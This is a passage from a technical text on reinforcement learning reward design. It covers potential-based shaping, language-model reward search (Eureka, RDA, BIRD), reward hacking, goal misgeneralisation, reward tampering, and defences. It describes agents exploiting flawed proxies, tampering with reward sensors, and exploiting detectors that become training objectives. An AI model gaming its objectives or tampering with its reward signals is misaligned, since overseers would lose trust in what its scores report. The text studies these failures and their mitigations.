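Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is 0 in every state that ends an episode, the term for $s_T$ is 0. In an endless episode, discounting shrinks that term toward 0 as long as the potentials are bounded. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

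If cell 4 of the corridor has a potential of 0.3 and every other cell has a potential of 0, entering cell 4 from cell 3 adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 to the reward, and leaving it in either direction subtracts 0.3. One circle from cell 3 to cell 4 and back has a discounted return of 0.27 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0. Finishing from cell 3 has a discounted return of 0.27 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

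| Behaviour from cell 3 | +1 for cell 5 only | With a 0.3 bonus for cell 4 | With a potential of 0.3 at cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to cell 5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Circle between cells 3 and 4 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

A mistaken hint does not change which path is best. If the designer puts the potential on cell 2 instead, the detour to the left still earns 0.73, the same as without shaping, and going straight still earns more.

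Without discounting, the extra rewards along any path that returns to its starting state must add up to zero, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that extra rewards without the potential-based form change the best policy in at least one environment. A bonus of another form may be harmless in a particular environment, as the bonus of 0.1 was, but the designer can't be sure without knowing the dynamics. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to all changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

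The guarantee can fail in practice if a state that ends the episode has a potential above 0. For example, if cell 1 ends the episode and has a potential of 2, walking there from cell 3 earns 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, which is more than the 0.9 for reaching cell 5.

Reward clipping can also break it. Suppose cell 4 has a potential of 3 and the program clips every reward to between −1 and 1, as DQN did. The reward should be 2.7 for entering cell 4 and −3 for leaving it, but clipping changes these to +1 and −1. Each circle then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so circling forever is worth 0.53, while finishing is worth 0.1.

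It may seem odd that a reward can help learning without changing the best policy. The explanation is that a potential works like an initial guess at the value function. When we add shaping to the one-step surprise that PPO uses to estimate advantages, we get

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = r + \gamma\bigl[V(s')+\Phi(s')\bigr] - \bigl[V(s)+\Phi(s)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the surprise for an agent without shaping whose critic predicts $V+\Phi$ instead of $V$. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves a similar result for algorithms that store $Q$ values. An agent with shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without shaping whose $Q$ values start higher by the potential. Potential-based shaping is therefore one way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice to keep hints out of the goal's specification.

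The ideal potential is the best policy's value function. With potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 at cells 2, 3 and 4, a step right from cell 3 earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 and a step left earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.17, so the agent can tell which move is better after trying each once. But a designer who already knew these values would not need to train an agent. Ng and colleagues suggest basing potentials on the distance to the goal or on completed subgoals. These potentials are guesses, and a bad guess can slow learning.

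The theorem also doesn't help with terms that are meant to change the best policy. A designer may penalise a robot for using energy because energy costs money, and someone still has to decide how to weigh that penalty against speed.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask which reward makes an actual learning agent behave well, given that the agent has limited time and may never find the best policy. Researchers now call this the reward design problem:

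$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards the designer is considering, and $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces in environment $M$ with reward $R$. The fitness function $F$ scores the result on the true objective and is unrelated to the shaping reward $F(s,s')$ above. Singh and colleagues score the agent's whole lifetime, including its early mistakes, while later work usually scores the trained policy.

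In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives in a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 on every step when it is not hungry. A meal satisfies it for only one step. It cannot eat while thirsty, but drinking does not directly raise its fitness. They tested 3,240 rewards, each of which assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each reward, they trained agents over lifetimes of 75,000 steps using Q-learning, which estimates $Q$ from samples.

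The obvious reward, a positive number when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. Many rewards did better than any reward based on hunger alone, and all of these penalised the hungry agent for also being thirsty. The best penalty was small, at 0.04. Some rewards kept agents free of thirst much more of the time, but those agents gained less fitness.

With enough time, Q-learning could have learned from a hunger-based reward that drinking makes eating possible. The agents had limited time, and the thirst penalty helped by leaving them less to discover. The best reward therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. An agent that explored more efficiently might need a different thirst penalty or none, and one that knew the dynamics could plan directly from the true objective.

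Booth and colleagues found that people can overfit a reward to a particular learning algorithm and its settings, both in computational experiments and in a study that imitated how experts design rewards. This complicates the claim that one algorithm can solve diverse tasks. The standard interface lets an engineer replace PPO with SAC without changing the environment, but the environment's reward may contain numbers that somebody adjusted until PPO worked. A test that uses the same reward for both algorithms can then favour PPO.

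One remedy is to tune the reward and the settings together. Singh and colleagues did this on a small scale by choosing the best learning rate and amount of random exploration separately for each reward. However, testing ten rewards with ten combinations of settings each takes a hundred training runs, without any repeats.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts typically judge how good each state-action pair is separately. Rewards chosen this way can specify the wrong task, because the algorithm maximises their sum. The corridor bonus is a mistake of this kind. Entering cell 4 is better than entering cell 2, and 0.3 looks small next to 1, so somebody would notice the mistake only by adding up the rewards along a whole trajectory.

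A designer can therefore check a reward function quickly by adding up the rewards for a few trajectories. Suppose a self-driving car gets +1 for each metre it drives and −50 for a crash. Ignoring discounting, a car that drives 100 metres and then crashes gets a total of 50, while a car that stays parked gets 0. This reward function ranks crashing above staying parked, which is presumably not what the designer wants.

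Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use a more systematic version, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. They rank 500 trajectories by total reward under the reward function being tested, rank them again under the true one, and measure how well the two rankings agree. Outside an experiment, the true reward is unknown, so a person would have to do the second ranking.

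### Eureka: search with a language model

Designing a reward is a search problem, so a program can do it. Singh and colleagues tested every reward on their list, which is feasible for a reward defined by four coarse numbers but not for a robot hand's reward. Later methods evolved reward programs or tuned the weights of terms that people had written. Language models made it possible to generate the terms automatically too.

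Eureka, which Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2023, is the best-known system of this kind. It repeats four steps:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and the environment's source code, and writes a batch of reward functions in Python.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO, trains a separate policy with each reward.
3. The program scores every policy on the task and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
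4. The language model receives that score, together with statistics on how each term of the reward changed during training, and writes a new batch.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, documents one round of a run in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, with terms for reaching, pressing and centring, and all eight passed the automatic checks for coding errors. After a million steps of PPO training on each reward, the best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. The checks could not distinguish these two rewards, so training was needed to compare them.

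Lee, Subramanian and colleagues write in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the rewards produced by Eureka and its successor match or surpass expert-written ones on standard locomotion and manipulation tasks. But Eureka receives only numerical feedback. In one of their tests, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while keeping contact. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the target. The success rate was high, so the feedback didn't reveal the problem.

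### RDA: judging the behaviour from video

Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent (RDA) to address this. It uses a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, to divide the instruction into subtasks and write a reward term for each. RDA then trains policies, and the model rates videos of them on every subtask and explains its ratings. RDA keeps the reward whose policy has the best average rating and uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the code.

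In one round of the package task, the robot leaned on the box with its torso instead of using both hands. RDA responded by multiplying the reward for moving the box forward by the smaller of the two hands' contact measurements. If the measurements are 0.8 and 0, their average is 0.4 but the smaller is 0, so the robot gets no reward for moving the box until both hands touch it. The task success rate had reached 100% early in the search, when the rating for following the instruction was only 0.30. That rating was 0.68 by the last round.

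Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with two kinds of human-written reward, one dense and one given only for success. They used 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, and trained all the policies with SAC. "Alignment" is a rating from 0 to 1 of how well videos of the policy match the instruction.

| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
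|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the tabletop tasks, the success-only reward reached an alignment of just 0.28 and a success rate of 0.17. Although this reward defines success on those tasks, it produced much less success than the dense reward, which illustrates the trade-off between how faithfully a reward represents a task and how easy it is to learn from.

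These results are weaker evidence against human designers than they seem. Lee and colleagues took the human rewards unchanged from the benchmarks, whereas Eureka and RDA each tried 20 rewards per tabletop task and 40 per humanoid task, using the same learning algorithm as in the final comparison. This gave them the advantage of fitting their rewards to that algorithm. A person who could also test 40 versions with SAC would probably have done better.

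The alignment ratings also need some caution. They came from GPT-4.1, but RDA selected its rewards using GPT-5's ratings of similar videos, so it optimised for something close to the measure that Lee and colleagues used to judge it. The video feedback still seems to help. On two of the tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka that reused earlier policies raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83.

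RDA struggles when the reward for an early subtask conflicts with a later one. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy an input that identifies the current subtask.

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, take a similar approach to instructions about how to do subtasks and in what order. A language model writes one reward for choosing the next subtask and another for carrying it out. The first reward can depend on the previous subtask. They prove that such pairs can express more than a single reward that depends only on the state and action. The method is another way of adding memory, and it requires a suitable list of subtasks.

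### BIRD: which parts of the search help

By 2026, Eureka had many variants, which their developers had tested with different language models, learning algorithms and tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs such methods in shared code, and compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each method trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, except CARD, which trained four policies.

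REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines them with an evolutionary method, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. Apart from REvolve, no method consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than one would expect given that it had a tenth of the training.

The team then tested 30 individual design choices by adding each to Eureka, RDA or CARD on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

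- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most of its own reward during training, instead of the final version;
- summarising the feedback for the language model;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- showing the language model a history of four turns.

The other 26 choices showed no clear benefit, including giving advice on reward engineering, adding the environment's source code to the prompt, and keeping 16 rewards instead of one. With 30 comparisons at the 95% confidence level, about one choice might appear to help by chance, so the list of four may include a false positive. The results also come from only two of the four groups of tasks.

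Combining simple choices worked well. Starting from RDA, the team tried 24 configurations on four tasks and arrived at ERA-U, which ranks rewards by a model's judgement of videos. ERA-S differs only in ranking them by the reward that came with the benchmark. Across the 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and they kept those places when the team excluded every task used in development.

Another test measured whether the rewards became more like the benchmark's own reward over the five rounds. It used a measure called EPIC, which treats two rewards as identical if they differ only in potential-based shaping. The language model's rewards started much closer to the benchmark's than random rewards were, but they did not get closer overall. Across 40 combinations of method and task on one benchmark, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Closeness also didn't predict which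 rewards produced good policies. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that the most useful reward for a learner can differ from the true objective.

Much of the benefit seems to come from testing many rewards and choosing the best. Eureka tested 16 rewards per task, either all in one round or spread over several rounds with feedback. On seven of ten tasks, the number of rounds made little difference. On the other three, which were harder, a single round did worst, so feedback helped.

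The learning algorithm also affects how much the reward matters. The team used PPO with default settings on the two benchmarks where it tested the design choices, because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward. A better algorithm can reduce the need for careful guidance from the reward, but it can't correct a reward that is maximized by the wrong behavior.

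### Walking backwards with a good score

All these searches need a score that represents the true objective, and a person has to supply that score or choose a judge to produce it. To check how well the scores matched what people wanted, two members of the BIRD team rated 257 videos of trained policies. They judged whether the robot completed the task and, on most videos, whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they would expect. The next table shows the correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark scores, where 1 means that both put the videos in the same order and 0 means no relation.

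| Tasks | Videos | Correlation of human ratings with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, a robot arm with simple objects | 79 | 0.78 |
| Gym, simple walking and balancing bodies | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax, a robot that cares for a patient | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench, walking and crawling | 67 | 0.26 |

Part of the disagreement on Assistax arose because a video may not show people whether a tool is touching the patient, or how hard it is pressing. One policy that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The benchmark's reward had failed to rule out a serious injury.

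On HumanoidBench, the reward itself was at fault for unnatural movement. The walking reward combines an upright posture, a speed close to 1 metre per second and low effort. Of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Training could have caused this, especially since each policy had only a million steps, a tenth of what Lee and colleagues used. To rule that out, the team wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned rewards comparable to those of the best trained policies.

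The study is small. Both raters were authors, and they agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Whether a robot arm moves naturally is partly a matter of taste. The humanoid results depend less on taste, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and most people would agree that hopping backwards isn't walking.

Using a model as the judge, as RDA does, would not necessarily solve this. On policies with high benchmark scores, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for human raters. The judge was least accurate on the best policies, which makes it harder to keep improving them. The model also rated videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task, and the team noticed this only when people looked at the videos.

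A more detailed description may not be enough either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked a language model to write rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and highway driving, but did not train any policies. Even with an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the model often wrote a reward that was no better aligned than one it wrote with no description. The researchers got better results by having the model propose measurable quantities and then learning their weights from comparisons between imagined outcomes.

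Language models have therefore automated the repeated adjustment of terms and weights, a tedious part of reward design, at least in simulation. A search on HumanoidBench took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor, but training 40 policies on a physical humanoid would be slow and would probably break the robot. The search works best on tasks like pressing a button, where a program can check success and how the robot does it hardly matters. For a robot that washes a patient, someone still has to decide how much force is too much and make sure the score accounts for it.

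## What a strong learner does with a wrong reward

PPO and SAC cannot detect a mistake in the reward. Neither algorithm has a basis for preferring the intended solution to an exploit that earns the same return, and a good algorithm will tend to find an exploit that earns more.

### The boat that did not finish the race

Most people would say the goal of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

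The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

The algorithm had worked correctly. A benchmark that recorded only the score would have listed this agent as better than humans at boat racing. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The corridor bonus made circling worth more than finishing for the same reason. But the points for targets came with the game, and OpenAI's researchers did not add them to help an agent learn. The game's human players presumably wanted to win the race anyway.

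### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a higher return on a proxy reward could mean a lower return on the true objective. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

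$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Otherwise they are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy return than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but a lower true return. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

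Wrong weights can also be harmless or harmful, depending on the rooms' true values. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable. It gives more reward for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen, although together they are worth only 2.5.

These safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can act at random. In the earlier case, each room is worth 1 and the proxy covers the attic and the bedroom. One policy always cleans only the attic. Another always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten.

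| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Attic always | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen always, attic 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The policy with the higher proxy return has the lower true return, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with a finite number of states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless for training. Potential-based shaping is safe because it doesn't change the order.

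The proof describes each policy by its discounted visit counts, as Abel and colleagues' algorithm for finding a reward does. If $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the count for action $a$ in state $s$, the expected return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The return is linear in these counts, so each reward has a single direction in which its return rises fastest, the same at every point. If all of the policy's action probabilities can vary a little, a small step from its point in any direction the environment allows leads to another policy. Unless the two rewards have the same direction, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. In the cleaning example, such a step is to clean the attic slightly less and the kitchen more.

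The theorem still applies if we consider only the policies whose proxy return is within a small margin of the best, or only the nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain a solid region.

The result changes for a finite set of policies, which contains no such region. For any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that gives at least two policies different returns but doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. One way to find it is to gradually change the true reward into its negative, avoiding any reward that makes all the policies equal. This eventually reverses every ranking, and two policies must tie just before the first reversal. The reward at that point is an unhackable proxy because it has lost a distinction without reversing any.

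This construction is of limited use to a designer because it starts from the true reward, which the designer usually can't write down. PPO and SAC also search by gradually changing the probabilities in stochastic policies, not by choosing from a finite list.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy with a low proxy return would do a great deal of good, such as one by which a dishwashing robot solves climate change, even though training would be very unlikely to find that policy. In the cleaning example, the best policy for the attic-and-bedroom proxy still cleans at least two of the three rooms, so the result is not disastrous. The theorem shows that optimising almost any imperfect proxy could lower the true return, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in practice.

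### When more capable learners do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulated environments. They divided the flaws into three kinds:

- Misweighting: the proxy measures the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights.
- Ontological: the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
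- Scope: the proxy measures too small an area or period, such as traffic on only one stretch of road.

They used PPO for traffic control and pandemic policy, SAC for insulin doses and IMPALA for the Atari game Riverraid. To vary the learner's capability, they mainly changed the number of parameters in the actor and critic, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True return fell | Sudden shift |
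|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed replaces commuting time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near a merge | scope | yes | yes |
| Pandemic | too small a penalty for illness | misweighting | no | no |
| Pandemic | ignores political cost | ontological | yes | yes |
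| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | rewards survival and penalises shooting | ontological | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk replaces the patient's costs | ontological | yes | no |

In one traffic task, cars had to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The algorithm controlled some of the cars, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with large networks stopped on the ramp and never merged.

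A simple calculation shows why stopping earns a higher reward. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all ten travel at 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. If it stops, the other nine travel at 30 and the average is 27. Over 3 kilometres, the nine drivers save 20 seconds each, but the tenth never arrives.

This change in behaviour appeared suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, so results from smaller networks would have given little warning. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before clear signs of infection. That kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it caused political damage that the proxy reward did not include.

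Checking whether a proxy rises and falls with the true objective does not reliably catch a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two over 30 runs of each policy they checked. It was negative in only one of the four environments they tested, the merging task with average speed as the proxy, but reward hacking also occurred where it was strongly positive. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for policies from early in training, so an early check would have been too reassuring.

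Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. In Riverraid, when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the proxy with too little weight on smooth movement, the true return rose at first and then fell, although this proxy appears harmless in the table. In traffic control, giving the agent finer control of acceleration lowered the true return but left the proxy return about the same.

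These results don't show how common reward hacking is, because the researchers wrote the flawed proxies themselves. The insulin result also depends on a debatable choice of true objective. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who wants the lowest cost, but a patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the lower risk.

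More capability can also help under an imperfect reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. The true objective was the game's score, which players normally raise by destroying enemies. Agents with larger networks flew more skilfully, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so their scores rose. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which let them survive without playing.

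A better general algorithm makes a good reward more useful and a bad one more dangerous. An engineer who replaces PPO with a stronger algorithm may get different behaviour from the same reward, because earlier tests covered only the policies that PPO could find. Engineers therefore have to recheck the reward whenever the learner improves.

### Too little learning

Unwanted behaviour doesn't always mean that the reward is wrong. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives an example from a teaching program in which an agent crosses a grid of 25 cells. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives a reward of +10. Entering either of two pits ends the episode, and the nearer pit is four steps from the start. Each step before the last gives a reward of −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The pits normally give a reward of −10, but students can change it.

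When Jueng set the pit reward to +5, Q-learning ended up in a pit in all ten runs. This looks like reward hacking, and Jueng at first took it for that. But the returns from the start are

$$\text{goal: } 0.95^7\times 10 - 0.1\,(1+0.95+\cdots+0.95^6) \approx 6.38$$

$$\text{pit: } 0.95^3\times 5 - 0.1\,(1+0.95+0.95^2) \approx 4.00$$

The best policy for the edited reward still goes to the goal, but the agent kept reaching a pit first, which ended the episode before it could find anything better. With a pit reward of +20, the pit is worth about 16.86, so the best policy goes to the pit, and Q-learning again learned to go there in all ten runs. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774.

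The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better exploration would solve the problem at +5, but at +20 it would only make the agent find the pit more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward. Jueng could distinguish the two cases by computing the best policy, which requires knowing the environment's dynamics. For a humanoid robot, the nearest equivalent is to look for a well-behaved policy that earns more than the trained one. Finding such a policy would show that the agent has not learned enough, but failing to find one would leave the cause uncertain.

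### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right.

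An agent trained with PPO learned to complete these levels. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies well, but behaved as though its goal were to move right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

Goal misgeneralization differs from reward hacking in that the agent earns a low return under the reward it trained on. The boat in CoastRunners got a high score under its reward, but the CoinRun agent gets a low one whenever it misses the coin, so rewriting the reward would not help. In training, "reach the coin" and "move right" earned exactly the same return, so the algorithm had no information favouring either.

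Counting coins alone can hide an agent's failure to look for them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, a trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels with the coin placed at random, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found that PPO's two networks had learned different goals. The critic gave high values to positions at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases and kept moving right, away from the position the critic valued most.

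More varied training helps. CoinRun agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins elsewhere. But both remedies require someone to notice that the coin was always in the same place.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few varied levels may not be enough. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, the return is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 levels. Always going to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.001, which is too little for training to correct reliably. If the cheese is always somewhere else after training, the same policy could lose nearly all of the return.

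The proposed remedy is to train more often on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the program selects those levels without anyone having to identify the mistake. In this maze, random selection failed until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods worked at 1%.

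But the best possible return is hard to estimate. In a harder game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than random selection when it had to estimate that return from the agent's own attempts. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels and that training can include them.

### Reward tampering

In a Markov decision process, an action can change the state but not the reward function. A physical robot, however, might be able to interfere with the sensors and computer that produce its reward, because they are part of the same world. Researchers call this reward tampering.

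In Haarnoja and colleagues' valve experiment, the reward came from a motor that measured the valve's angle. If a stronger hand pulled the motor loose and left its reading stuck at the target, the recorded reward would be at its maximum wherever the valve pointed. SAC could learn to do this without representing the sensor's purpose. If it happened once by accident, it would enter the replay buffer like any other high-reward step, and the critic would learn to value the actions that led to it.

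The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes interfering with the reward function itself, such as by rewriting the program that computes the reward, from interfering with its inputs, such as by covering a camera. The boat in CoastRunners did neither, because the game counted its points as designed.

Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, in which the corrupted reward is the proxy and the uncorrupted one is the true objective. They note that a reward function could in principle penalise all tampering if the state captured the tampering's effects. In practice, that penalty would need its own sensor and program, and the agent must be unable to alter those too. Greater capability can make the problem worse because a more dexterous robot can reach more of the equipment that measures it.

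### Defences and their limits

One way to limit reward hacking is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss this. In the Riverraid test where the true return rose and then fell, stopping at the peak would have produced the best policy. But finding the peak requires measuring the true return, at least occasionally, because a designer who sees only the proxy can't tell when the peak has passed. Stopping early can also do harm, as in Jueng's grid with a pit reward of +5, where the agent needed to learn more.

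Another defence is to keep the policy close to one that people have checked. A designer can subtract a penalty from the proxy return that grows with the distance from the trusted policy:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{trusted}})$$

Here $D$ measures how different the two policies are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. PPO's clip doesn't provide this protection because it compares each new policy with the one that collected the latest data, so many small steps can still take the agent far from its starting policy.

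Pan and colleagues tested whether such distances reveal reward hacking, but not whether penalising them prevents it. They compared each policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy from a small or medium-sized network. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task. One scored 89% on a traffic task but 45% on the pandemic task, and another scored 88% on the pandemic task but 57% on a different traffic task.

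A policy can be far from the reference policy because it is much better, so a strong penalty on distance would also prevent large improvements. Pan and colleagues add that if a detector becomes part of the training objective, the agent may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a narrower guarantee for a method that corrects a proxy reward. The corrected and true rewards are not hackable relative to a set of only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the corrected reward. The guarantee doesn't cover other policies that training may pass through or stop at.

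Constraints instead target particular behaviour. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested a simulated robot that could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward used a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt, while the true objective was the amount of dirt delivered to the bin. A DQN agent trained on the proxy hid two pieces of dirt and delivered none.

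Osei then added a penalty of 2 each time the robot hid dirt, and another if it was still holding dirt at the end of the episode. The new agent hid nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, but it finished the episode holding a third, which the penalty was meant to discourage. It had also trained for longer and learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty alone may not explain the improvement.

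The example also reveals a deeper difficulty. If we count these events without the factor of 2, every episode satisfies

$$\text{proxy total} = \text{true total} + \text{cost total}$$

Subtracting the cost once from the proxy total would therefore give the true objective. Osei could write the right cost only because she knew both ways to cheat, and with that knowledge she could have written the right reward. Constraints are more useful when a designer can state a limit, such as a maximum force, but not the whole objective, though they don't prevent exploits that nobody has thought of.

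A designer can instead make the agent treat its reward as uncertain. Inverse reward design, a 2017 method by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. If somebody wrote a delivery robot's reward while thinking only of dry pavements, the lack of a penalty for driving on ice is little evidence that ice is acceptable, so a cautious robot should avoid it. Pan and colleagues report that the method reduced reward hacking from a faulty sensor reading in a navigation grid of 10 by 10 cells, which is much simpler than a city street.

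Singha (2026) trains several critics in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* and gives less weight to rewards when the critics disagree or human ratings vary. If three critics value an action at 9, 10 and 11, the agent can rely on the average more than if they value it at 2, 10 and 18. Singha claims up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents, but the paper is a single-author preprint and the "human" ratings came from three simulated annotators.

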